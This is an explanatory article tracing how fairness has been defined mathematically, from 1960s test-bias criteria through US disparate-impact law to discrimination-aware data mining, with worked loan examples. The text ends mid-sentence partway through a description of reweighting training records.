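# How computer science has defined fairness, from statistical criteria to causal models

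## What a fairness definition has to specify

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field of computer science and statistics, try to define mathematically when a score or an automated decision treats people fairly, for instance in lending, hiring or pretrial release. In the 1960s, around the time the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in hiring in the United States, researchers who studied educational and employment tests began to argue over what made a test fair. Computer scientists began to work on their own formal definitions in the late 2000s. Many more joined after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict who will reoffend.

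Computer scientists have not agreed on one definition of fairness, and some of the proposed definitions cannot be satisfied at the same time. Anyone who writes a definition has to choose which groups to compare and what to compare between them, and has to assume something, often without saying so, about where unfairness comes from. A definition that works when the records are faulty may be useless when they accurately describe an unjust society.

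### Predicting, then deciding

In the basic setting, a lender, school or employer must make decisions about many people before it knows the outcome it cares about. A lender, for example, cannot yet know whether an applicant will repay, so it predicts repayment from what it does know and acts on the prediction.

Four letters describe the setting. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not discriminate. In the simplest case there are two groups, and A is 0 or 1. X is the features, the other information the lender has on record, such as income and credit history. Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the prediction. It is also the decision in the simplest case, where the lender approves exactly the people it expects to repay. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues,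 2021), a survey of the field's definitions, uses a separate letter, D, for the decision. A vertical bar means "given" or "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the share of group 0 that the lender approves.

Ŷ usually comes from a score, an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender picks a threshold and approves everyone who reaches it. Mitchell and colleagues treat accurate scoring with the same threshold for everyone as a fairness definition in its own right, single-threshold fairness, and list its assumptions. A single threshold gives the best total result only if the value of each decision does not depend on the others, and if a mistake is equally harmful whoever suffers it. Neither assumption is obviously true of loans. Refusing one member of a family can make it harder for another to repay, and being refused a loan for education is a different harm from being refused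 one of the same size for a vacation home.

### One lender, two groups

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group 0, 600 would repay, and in group 1, 400 would. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 600 | 400 |
| Approvals among them | 480 | 320 |
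| Would not repay (Y = 0) | 400 | 600 |
| Approvals among them | 80 | 120 |
| All approvals (Ŷ = 1) | 560 | 440 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is positive, which is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves, and it is 0.8 in both groups. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of applicants who would not repay that the lender approves, and it is 0.2 in both groups. The lender also makes the correct decision for 800 applicants in each group.

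Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the rate of positive decisions to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

This lender fails it, with approval rates of 0.56 and 0.44. The arithmetic behind the gap is short:

approval rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For group 0 this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and for group 1, 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Only the base rate differs between the groups. If the lender keeps the other two rates equal across groups, it can meet demographic parity only by approving repayers and non-repayers equally often, which would make its predictions useless for telling them apart.

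Statisticians express the same facts through independence. Two variables are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A, written Ŷ ⊥ A. Independence can also be conditional, holding within each subset of people who share a value of another variable. The lender approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whatever their group. So Ŷ is independent of A given Y, written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, even though Ŷ and A are dependent in the whole population. Equalized odds requires this conditional independence. It became prominent in 2016 together with a rival criterion, predictive parity, which conditions on the positive decision instead.

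Researchers disagree about whether the 12-point gap in approvals is itself unfair. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to look at decisions alone. People may prefer one decision whatever their outcome would have been, as defendants prefer release to detention. Outcomes may also be missing, or less accurate for one group than for another, whereas anyone can count the decisions. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a simple comparison of rates mixes bias with the influence of legitimate features. If men and women differ in education, and education matters for the task, their selection rates can differ for that reason, and equalizing the rates may make the system less useful. Comparing rates can also miss bias, since a ranking can look fair on average while consistently placing members of one group below other people with identical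 relevant features.

Sometimes a decision-maker wants parity even though the predictions are right. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical office that assigns unemployed people to computer courses or vocational training. If women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses, the assignment that maximises employment sends every woman to vocational training and every man to computer courses. An office that wants both groups to have equal access to both programmes will reject that assignment, however accurate it is.

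All the criteria so far are observational, which means they depend only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables and the prediction, or how often each combination of values occurs. Their main practical advantage is that, as Bearth and colleagues note, anyone with a sample from that distribution can check them, up to sampling error.

### Where unfairness can enter

Nothing in the table explains why 600 people in one group would repay and only 400 in the other. The usual explanation is "biased data", which Mitchell and colleagues use to cover two separate problems. Societal bias is the gap between the world as it should be and the world as it is, while statistical bias is the gap between the world as it is and the world as recorded in the data. The lender's own choices come on top of both. Most of the examples below are from Mitchell and colleagues.

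1. Social conditions before any data exist. If employers pay women less, a complete and accurate record of incomes still carries that injustice into the lender's decisions.
2. The recorded labels. A lender's records of past repayment may cover only formal banks, and immigrant communities, at least historically, did more of their borrowing informally. In criminal justice, rearrest stands in for crime, so a group that the police arrest more readily looks more criminal.
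3. Sampling. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a model that it trains only on past borrowers may be wrong about everyone else. Even the pool of applicants is a selection, since lenders choose whom to approach with offers.
4. The choice of features. Leaving out A is not enough if the remaining features correlate with it. A feature through which group membership can be inferred, or can influence the decision, is a proxy; a home address is a common example. Choices about features also reflect views about what should count against people. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, although the bankruptcy still happened.
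5. The predictor. Two models with different mathematical forms can give the same person different scores, and can produce different gaps between groups, from the same data.
6. The use of its output. A loan officer may follow the score for some applicants and overrule it for others. The menu of decisions matters as well: a lender that can only grant or deny has no way to offer a smaller loan or a different interest rate.

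Several of these can operate together. For example, heavy policing of one group is a social condition that also makes arrests a worse measure of crime.

The difference between them matters because different problems can produce the same table. Suppose that 600 people in group 1 would repay, as in group 0, but the records wrongly list 200 of them as non-repayers. If the lender approves those 200 at the same 20% rate as others listed as non-repayers, 40 of them get loans. The lender then approves 320 + 40 = 360 of the 600 real repayers in group 1, which is 60%, against 80% in group 0. The equal true positive rates in the table would be an artefact of bad labels, and better records would expose the problem. If, instead, exclusion from well-paid work has left 600 members of group 1 unable to repay, the records are already correct, so improving them would not help.

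### Causes and interventions

To tell such cases apart, a definition needs claims about what causes what. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A small one is enough for the basic vocabulary. Let A be the applicant's group, X income (1 for high, 0 for low) and Ŷ the lender's decision, with these arrows:

A → X → Ŷ, and also A → Ŷ

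Group influences income, income influences the decision, and group influences the decision directly as well. A structural causal model adds an equation that produces each variable from its causes and from background factors, written U, which stand for everything outside the graph. Let half the applicants belong to each group, and let U₁ and U₂ be independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One possible model, with numbers separate from those in the table, is:

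X = 1 if U₁ < 0.75 − 0.5A, and 0 otherwise

Ŷ = 1 if U₂ < 0.4 + 0.4X − 0.2A, and 0 otherwise

The first equation implies that 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 have high incomes. The second implies that a member of group 1 has a 20 percentage point lower chance of approval than a member of group 0 with the same income. Overall, the lender approves 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1.

Income is a mediator in this graph, meaning that it lies on a causal path between two other variables. Of the 40-point gap between the groups, 20 points come from the direct arrow and 20 come through income. Deciding whether both halves are objectionable, or only the direct one, requires a moral judgment that can't be derived from the equations.

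A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and A is a confounder of income and approval. The lender approves 75% of people with high incomes and 25% of people with low incomes, a gap of 50 points. Part of that gap exists because people with high incomes mostly belong to group 0, which the lender favours regardless of income, so raising someone's income would add less than 50 points to their chance of approval.

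An intervention removes this distortion by setting a variable to a value from outside and cutting the arrows into it. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the first equation with X = 1, so everyone has a high income whatever their group. The lender then approves 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, or 70% overall. Under do(X = 0) it approves 30%, so the effect of income on approval is 40 percentage points. P(Ŷ = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.70 is the approval rate if everyone were given a high income, whereas P(Ŷ = 1 | X = 1) = 0.75 is the rate among people who already have one. Since 2017, computer scientists have also built fairness definitions on counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened to one particular person rather than what would happen across a population.

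A causal definition requires someone to supply a causal graph, and data alone rarely settle which graph is right. Bearth and colleagues use an observational criterion for this reason, and accept that it addresses only the observable side of unfairness, not its causes.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law similarly distinguishes how a decision is made from its results. The law firm Benesch describes disparate treatment as harm to an employee specifically because of race, gender, age or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is unintended harm to a protected group from a policy that seems neutral. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court found that a correctional facility's minimum height and weight requirements for staff had a disparate impact on women.

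Unequal results alone do not make a policy unlawful. In lending, the doctrine covers policies that have discriminatory effects and lack a legitimate business justification, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, which Rouzer (2026) wrote for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Similarly, under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity (National Law Review, 2026).

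The Guidelines also include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule concerns hiring, but the calculation works for any decision. For the lender in the table, the ratio is 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79, which is just below the threshold, and eight more approvals in group 1 would raise it to 0.80.

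A fixed threshold like this does not account for group size. With 25 applicants in each group, 14 approvals against 11 would give the same ratio of 0.79, and one more approval in group 1 would raise it to 0.86. The 12-point gap is more than five times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation) with 1,000 applicants per group, but less than one standard error with 25. Ferrara argues that auditors should replace fixed thresholds with statistical tests that adapt to group size, because fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

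Computer scientists often say "disparate impact" for any failure of demographic parity, which ignores whether the disparity is justified. Disparate treatment is harder to express formally. Deleting A from the data does not guarantee equal treatment, because proxies remain. Demographic parity does not guarantee it either. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the overall rates while members of the group still face a different decision rule. In the causal graph, the direct arrow from A to Ŷ comes closest to disparate treatment, and the path through income can produce disparate impact. The match is loose because a court in a treatment case wants to know the reason for a decision, and an arrow shows only that A influences it.

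In 2025 an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to close nearly all pending worker complaints based on disparate impact alone. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from its lending rules, effective July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The National Urban League is challenging that change in court. The Justice Department also concluded that year that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful, according to the federal personnel office, OPM (2026).

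## 1966 to 1976: the first mathematical definitions, for educational and employment tests

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including universities, and Title VII barred discrimination by employers. Neither defined a discriminatory test. According to Camilli's *Test fairness* (2006), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was reading Title VII by 1966 to cover disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact challenges in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). An employer whose test screened out more Black than white applicants now had to care whether the test exaggerated the difference between the groups or measured it correctly.

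*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history of this research, describes the case of Leon Myart, a Black man who applied for a job at Motorola. In 1964 an Illinois state examiner found that the company's five-minute screening test did not allow for inequalities in applicants' backgrounds. The Illinois Supreme Court then found that Myart had passed the test, and it declined to rule on whether the test was fair. In 1969 the new Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests. Defenders of testing worried that alternatives such as interviews would be more subjective.

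### Cleary and Guion: predicting success

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal definition. Suppose a college plots its students' SAT scores against their later grades and draws the line that best predicts grades from scores, called a regression line. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, counted the test as biased for members of a group if predictions from a common line were consistently too high or too low for them. If R is the test score and Y the later grade, an unbiased test satisfies

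average Y given R and A = 0 is the same as average Y given R and A = 1

at every score. For example, if the line predicts a grade average of 2.4 for a certain score, but Black students with that score go on to average 2.6, and the same happens at other scores, the test underpredicts their grades. Cleary thought "unfair" a natural word for that case in particular.

To test the SAT, Cleary needed colleges with enough Black students to fit a separate line, and found only three. Most colleges kept no record of race, so Cleary determined students' race from identification photographs, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP and an admissions office. In two eastern colleges, the lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. In the third college, in the southwest, the lines differed significantly, and the common line overpredicted Black students' grades, so by this definition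 the test was slightly biased in their favour. Cleary drew no general conclusion from these three colleges.

Temp's *Test Bias* (1971), a follow-up at 13 institutions, looked particularly for the opposite problem, underprediction of Black students' grades. Cole's *Bias in Selection*, a research report for the American College Testing Program, reported that underprediction was very rare in the studies available by then. Usually the two lines were similar, or the line for white students was higher. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that later and larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. They add that the SAT may still be biased against Black students, but less than the grades are.

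Robert Guion, who studied employment, proposed in 1966 that unfair discrimination exists when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. His definition resembles what computer scientists now call individual fairness. It is hard to apply because nobody can observe a probability of success, and an employer sees only whether the people it hired did well.

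Einhorn and Bass turned Guion's idea into a procedure in 1971. The employer chooses a minimum chance of success, say 70%, and sets a cut-off score for each group so that an applicant exactly at the cut-off has that chance. Cole noticed that this puts a group at a disadvantage if the test predicts poorly for its members. To be 70% sure of an applicant, the employer needs a prediction about half a standard error above the pass mark for the job, and the standard error is larger in such a group. Its members therefore need a higher predicted performance to be hired, although they did not choose the test.

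### Thorndike: selecting in proportion to success

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could satisfy Cleary's definition and still exclude most of the people in one group who would have succeeded. One of Cole's worked examples shows this. A college has 100 places, 400 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants. One regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased in Cleary's sense. The correlation between score and later performance is 0.5. A correlation measures how close two variables are to a linear relation, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one falls as the other rises).

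The minority group's average is one standard deviation below the majority's on the test but only half a standard deviation below it in performance. Half of the majority applicants and 31% of the minority applicants could succeed. But if the college takes the 100 applicants with the highest scores, it admits 23.9% of the majority and 4.5% of the minority. It admits more than a third of the majority applicants who could succeed, but only about a tenth of the minority applicants who could.

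Thorndike wanted each group's share of selections to match its share of successes. In terms of the four possible results of a decision, the ratio

(TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

should be the same in every group. TP (true positives) counts the people selected who would succeed, FP (false positives) the people selected who would fail, and FN (false negatives) the people rejected who would have succeeded. The top of the fraction is everyone selected and the bottom is everyone who would succeed. In Cole's example this means admitting 13.3% of the minority and 21.6% of the majority, which takes a lower cut-off score for minority applicants. Thorndike accepted that. He also saw that fairness based on each individual's predicted performance and fairness based on group success rates "will always be in conflict".

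The lender from the previous section fails this criterion in the other direction, with ratios of 560/600, or 0.93, in group 0 and 440/400, or 1.10, in group 1.

A weakness of the ratio is that it depends on what someone decides to count as success. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, a suitable pass mark for performance can make any disparity in selection satisfy the standard. In Cole's example, the minority's success rate is 62% of the majority's. For the same applicants, that figure falls to 42% if the college raises its pass mark by one standard deviation, and rises to 82% if it lowers the mark by the same amount.

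### Darlington's four correlations

Cleary's lines and Thorndike's ratios were hard to compare directly. In 1971, Richard Darlington translated both into correlations and added two more criteria. Here, ρ_AR is the correlation between group and score, ρ_AY is the correlation between group and outcome, and ρ_RY is the correlation between score and outcome. Each criterion gives the value ρ_AR should have.

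If we treat the lender's decision as the score and code the groups so that the correlations are positive, ρ_AY is 0.2 and ρ_RY is 0.6. Because the groups are equal in size and the lender approves half of all applicants, ρ_AR equals the gap in approval rates. The last column gives the approvals each criterion requires if the lender still makes 1,000 loans and its decisions stay as strongly correlated with repayment.

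| Criterion | Required ρ_AR | Value here | Approvals in groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cleary | ρ_AY / ρ_RY | 0.33 | 667 and 333 |
| 2. Thorndike | ρ_AY | 0.20 | 600 and 400 |
| 3. No direct link from group to score | ρ_AY × ρ_RY | 0.12 | 560 and 440 |
| 4. No correlation with group | 0 | 0 | 500 and 500 |

Under criterion 1, once the lender knows the score, knowing the group does not improve its prediction of the outcome. Criterion 3 swaps the score and the outcome, so that among people with the same outcome, the score is unrelated to the group. The actual lender, whose true and false positive rates are equal across groups, meets criterion 3 and fails the others. Criterion 4 is close to demographic parity. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that the correlation conditions match the modern independence conditions exactly only when the variables are normally distributed, because otherwise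 uncorrelated variables can still be dependent.

Criteria 1 and 2 conflict unless ρ_AY = 0 or ρ_RY = 1, because together they imply that ρ_AY / ρ_RY = ρ_AY. Comparing criterion 3 with either of them gives the same result. With a perfect test, the first three criteria agree on 600 and 400, but criterion 4 still requires 500 and 500. All four agree only if group and outcome are uncorrelated, which here means equal base rates.

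As the test gets worse, criterion 1 requires a larger gap between the groups, while criterion 3 requires a smaller one. If ρ_RY fell below 0.2 in this example, criterion 1 would require a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Thorndike's criterion is always between the two in the gap it requires, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

Overprediction of one group's grades, as in the SAT results, does not by itself show that a test favours that group. Of the applicants the lender approves, 80% would repay, but the figure is 86% in group 0 and 73% in group 1. Applying the overall figure to group 1 would overpredict its repayments, even though the lender makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Overpredicted grades can likewise result from imperfect prediction combined with different base rates.

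### Cole, Linn, and Petersen and Novick

Nancy Cole's own proposal, in 1973, started from the applicant. People who could succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection whatever their group:

P(selected | would succeed, A = 0) = P(selected | would succeed, A = 1)

This is equality of the true positive rate, which computer scientists reintroduced in 2016 as equality of opportunity. In the college example, it raises minority admissions to 16.4% and admits 32% of the potentially successful applicants in each group. Cole also argued that the rule rightly puts the burden of a poor test on the college. If the test works badly for minority applicants, the college has to either admit more of them to reach those who would succeed or find a better test.

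In Cole's examples, the expected success rate among those admitted fell modestly. The two largest drops were from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%. In the second case, 15.9% of minority applicants could have succeeded, yet selection by predicted performance admitted none of them. The populations were hypothetical, with normally distributed scores, but Cole modelled them on patterns from real admissions studies.

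Robert Linn described another criterion the same year without recommending it. Now called predictive parity, it requires that the share of selected people who succeed be equal across groups. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (Lewis, 1979) credited it to Einhorn and Bass. Their procedure is easy to confuse with Linn's criterion, but it equalises the chance of success for an applicant exactly at the cut-off, whereas Linn's averages over everyone above it.

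In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick asked what these criteria implied for the people an institution rejects. If the lender has money for only 500 loans, Thorndike's criterion gives 300 to group 0 and 200 to group 1, half the number of repayers in each. The lender then refuses 700 people in group 0, which has 400 people who would default, and 800 in group 1, which has 600. That is 1.75 refusals per defaulter in group 0 and 1.33 in group 1, so equalizing loans per repayer leaves refusals per defaulter unequal. Petersen and Novick showed that both ratios can be equal across groups only if every group's selection rate equals its success rate, or if all groups have the same success rate.

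They therefore considered pairs of conditions. One pair requires equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, which is the same condition as equalized odds. The other requires equal success rates among the selected and equal failure rates among the rejected. They recommended neither, because they believed each pair could be met only in unusual circumstances. They thought the first pair required the groups to have equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is wrong, and the lender is a counterexample.

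### What was supposed to be unfair

Part of this disagreement was about whether to judge the test or its use. Cleary and Darlington treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole took the test as given and judged how an institution used it, including its cut-off scores. Hutchinson and Mitchell connect Cleary's view with the position of a test developer, who may not know which applicants will take the test or how many places a college has. The division was not strict, since Cole read Cleary's definition as a selection rule too, one that uses a separate regression line for each group when the lines differ.

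A more serious problem for both camps was that all the criteria except fixed quotas and Darlington's fourth treated later grades or job performance as a fair measure. Thorndike called his own earlier discussion oversimplified because it had assumed that the outcome was "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". If professors mark Black students 0.2 grade points too low, a test that measures everyone's preparation correctly will overpredict Black students' grades, and Cleary's criterion will classify it as biased in their favour. A test with a matching bias against them would pass. Cole's rule has the same problem, because the professors' marks also determine who counts as potentially successful.

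John Hunter and Frank Schmidt made a related objection to Darlington's third criterion. Darlington had justified it with the causal argument that ability influences test scores. Hunter and Schmidt objected that researchers had no direct measure of ability, only stand-ins such as college grades, and that grades earned four years later cannot influence an entrance exam.

### Why the work stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* published a whole issue on fair selection. Hutchinson and Mitchell write that research on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped after that. They say this was because the criteria conflicted and nobody had a technical way to choose between them. Several of the participants had already reached that view. Linn wrote in 1976 that each model had values built into it, and Hunter and Schmidt tried to spell out those values by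 relating the criteria to ethical theories. In 2001, Cole wrote that some 30 years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

Some researchers preferred to make the value judgements explicit. Darlington had suggested that an institution decide how many points of performance it would give up to select a minority applicant, and add them to that applicant's predicted performance. With a bonus of half a standard deviation, Cole's college would admit 20% of each group. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to maximise expected utility, and Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, worked out the mathematics for cases where it only matters whether a person passes a set level of performance. This approach avoids contradictions between criteria, but someone still has to decide how much each result is worth for each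 group.

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 required employers to demonstrate, where feasible, that a test was fair, although they described fairness as "a developing concept". The Federal Aviation Administration had to validate its training programme for air traffic controllers, and Lewis, who worked there, compared the criteria of Thorndike, Cole and Linn in a simulation. It generated 100 samples of 1,000 people and randomly labelled 100 people in each sample as a minority. All three criteria performed about equally well, and Lewis found no compelling statistical reason to prefer one. The simulation could hardly have revealed such a reason, because both groups came from the same population and the criteria disagree only when groups differ.

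Test developers then began looking for bias in individual questions. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman defined a question as unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Developers usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so they no longer need grades or job ratings. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* cites the difficulty of finding an unbiased outcome measure as a reason for this approach. But if every question disadvantages a group equally, the total score does too, and comparing people with equal scores won't reveal the bias.

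In 1981 the federal employment service adopted its own correction, called race-norming, which ranked each test-taker only against others of the same ethnic group. The service introduced it without public debate, and by the mid-1980s it was highly controversial. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

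## 1996 to 2011: finding and removing discrimination in databases

In 1996, twenty years after research on test fairness stalled, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and sorted these biases by origin.

Preexisting bias comes from society, or from the people who order or design the system. For example, a program that advises on loans may mark applicants down for living in a poor or high-crime neighbourhood because its designers or clients want to avoid certain groups. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. If a program lists possible recipients for a donated organ and doctors rarely look past the first screen, patients on later screens are less likely to be chosen. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users differ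 from the people the designers had in mind. A cash machine with long written instructions works badly in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

Friedman and Nissenbaum offered no way to measure these biases. From 2008, researchers in data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, developed measures for one kind of preexisting bias, prejudice in past decisions. They assumed that officials and managers had treated some groups unfairly, and that a model trained on records of their decisions would repeat the unfair treatment. For example, if employers have refused certain jobs to pregnant women, a program that learns from their files will probably find a strong link between pregnancy and refusal and apply it as a general rule. The label Y in this research is therefore often a past decision rather than an outcome such as repayment.

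### Mining rules from past decisions

Discrimination can be hard to find even with complete records. A bank may treat women fairly on the whole and still refuse car loans to older women. An auditor who suspects this can check it, but nobody can guess every combination of features worth checking. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) proposed searching for them automatically, and *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) described the method in full.

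The method searches for classification rules of the form A, B → C, where A is membership of a protected group, B is the context (any combination of other features) and C is a decision, such as a bad credit rating. The confidence of a rule is the share of people matching A and B who received decision C. Its support is the share of all records that match A, B and C. The method has four steps.

1. The analyst lists the protected groups, which can be combinations such as older women.
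2. A program extracts every rule with enough support, for instance 1% of the records.
3. For each rule that mentions a protected group, the program computes the extended lift, which is the rule's confidence divided by the confidence of the same rule without the group: conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C).
4. The program reports every rule whose extended lift is at least α, a threshold that the analyst chooses as the boundary between lawful and unlawful treatment.

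In a made-up example from Ruggieri and colleagues, 25% of people in New York City get a bad credit rating, but 75% of Black people there do. The extended lift is the ratio of these rates, 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the rule linking being Black in New York City to bad credit counts as discriminatory at a threshold of α = 3.

Extended lift compares a group with the average for everyone in the context, including the group itself. The lender from the first section refuses 56% of group 1 and 50% of all applicants, so the lift is only 1.12. Including the group in the average limits the lift of large groups. If a group makes up 80% of the applicants, its lift for refusals cannot exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25, however badly the lender treats it.

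The result also depends on which decision the analyst counts. The German credit data is a standard test set with records of 1,000 bank customers. In one context in this data, 84.6% of a protected group had a good rating, compared with 96.3% of everyone, a ratio of 0.88 that looks harmless. For bad ratings, the figures are 15.4% and 3.7%, a ratio of more than 4. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, strong α-protection, which checks both ratios.

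With a minimum support of 1%, their program extracted 1.45 million rules about protected groups from these 1,000 records. In one rule, 27% of non-single women with unknown savings had a bad rating, compared with 17.8% of everyone with unknown savings, a lift of 1.52. In another, all non-single women over 52 who wanted to buy a used car had a bad rating, compared with 16.5% of all used-car buyers, a lift of 6.06.

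The second rule has a support of 0.3%, which means three people. A lift of 9, for people over 52 with large savings, came from two people. Among millions of rules, some will have a high lift by chance. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added tests of statistical significance, but testing millions of rules requires a much stricter standard than testing one.

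A worse problem is that the widely used version of the data has "severe errors in the coding information", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). The statistician Ulrike Grömping prepared a corrected version, in which the category that the rules treat as non-single women also includes single men. The findings about women therefore cover both women and men, although they still show how the method works.

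### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

An obvious remedy is to delete A before training a model. Researchers later named this fairness through unawareness. Pedreschi and colleagues called it naive, because other features combined with outside knowledge can reintroduce the discrimination. Their main example was redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods where mostly minorities live.

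Suppose the bank's records do not include race, but 95% of applicants from one New York neighbourhood get a bad rating. Census data show that 80% of the residents are Black. Out of 100 applicants who match these figures, 80 are Black and 5 avoid a bad rating. Even if all 5 are Black, 75 of the 80 Black applicants, or 93.75%, get a bad rating. Citywide, 25% of applicants do, so the extended lift for Black residents of the neighbourhood is at least 3.75.

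At least 15 of the neighbourhood's 20 other residents have bad ratings too, which is three times the citywide rate. A bank could produce these figures by avoiding the area because of race or because of past defaults, so the calculation doesn't show why the bank rates the neighbourhood badly.

For an entire protected group, only some of whom have the proxy, the general bound is

conf(A, B → C) ≥ (β₁ / β₂) × (γ + β₂ − 1)

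where γ is the rate of bad ratings among people with the proxy, β₂ is the share of those people who belong to the group, and β₁ is the share of the group who have the proxy. In the neighbourhood example β₁ is 1, because the group is by definition the Black residents of that neighbourhood.

Ruggieri and colleagues tested the bound on the German data after removing the protected attributes. In one context, 16.7% of people aged 30 or under had a bad rating, compared with 2.7% of everyone in that context. They assumed an analyst who knew that 95% of these young people were non-single women, and that at least 70% of the non-single women in the context were young. The share of non-single women with a bad rating is then at least (0.70/0.95) × (0.167 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8.6%, which gives a lift of at least 3.19. The actual lift, computed with the protected attributes restored, was 3.37.

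In the same way, the researchers recovered 390 rules with a strong lift of at least 4. But their background knowledge was unrealistically good, because they computed it from the same data whose protected attributes they had hidden. When they allowed only background rules with up to three conditions, the best rules they recovered were two with a lift of 2.45, so an auditor with ordinary census tables would probably miss many discriminatory rules.

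A model can learn the link between the proxy and the old decisions directly, without a census table. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained a decision tree (a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions) on four datasets, with and without the protected attribute. They measured the gap, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

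| Dataset | Gap with A | Gap without A |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Census Income | 16.48 | 16.65 |

Deleting A halved the gap in the Dutch data, where few other attributes correlate strongly with sex. It did not change the gap in Census Income, where marital status and relationship (husband or wife) nearly reveal a person's sex. An analyst can also delete such proxies, but many of them carry legitimate information. A postcode, for example, may indicate race and also local property prices, which matter to a mortgage lender.

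### Relabelling and reweighting

Kamiran and Calders defined discrimination as this gap in positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

where group 1 is the disadvantaged group. The gap is zero when demographic parity holds. They acknowledged that a ratio would have been just as defensible, and chose the difference because it is easy to interpret. They removed the gap from the training data and then trained an ordinary model on the result. The model could use A during training but not when it judged new applicants, since a decision-maker who consulted A in order to correct for it might be legally liable.

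Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants. Employers hired four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. One method, which they called massaging, changes the hired and rejected labels in pairs, one from each group. The number of pairs is the gap multiplied by the sizes of both groups and divided by the total number of applicants, here 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. A preliminary model ranks the applicants by their chance of being hired. The rejected woman with the highest score, 40%, is relabeled as hired, and the hired man with the lowest score, 69%, is relabeled as rejected. Each group then has three hires. They chose borderline cases because changing those labels should reduce accuracy the least.

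Reweighting leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. The weight of a record is

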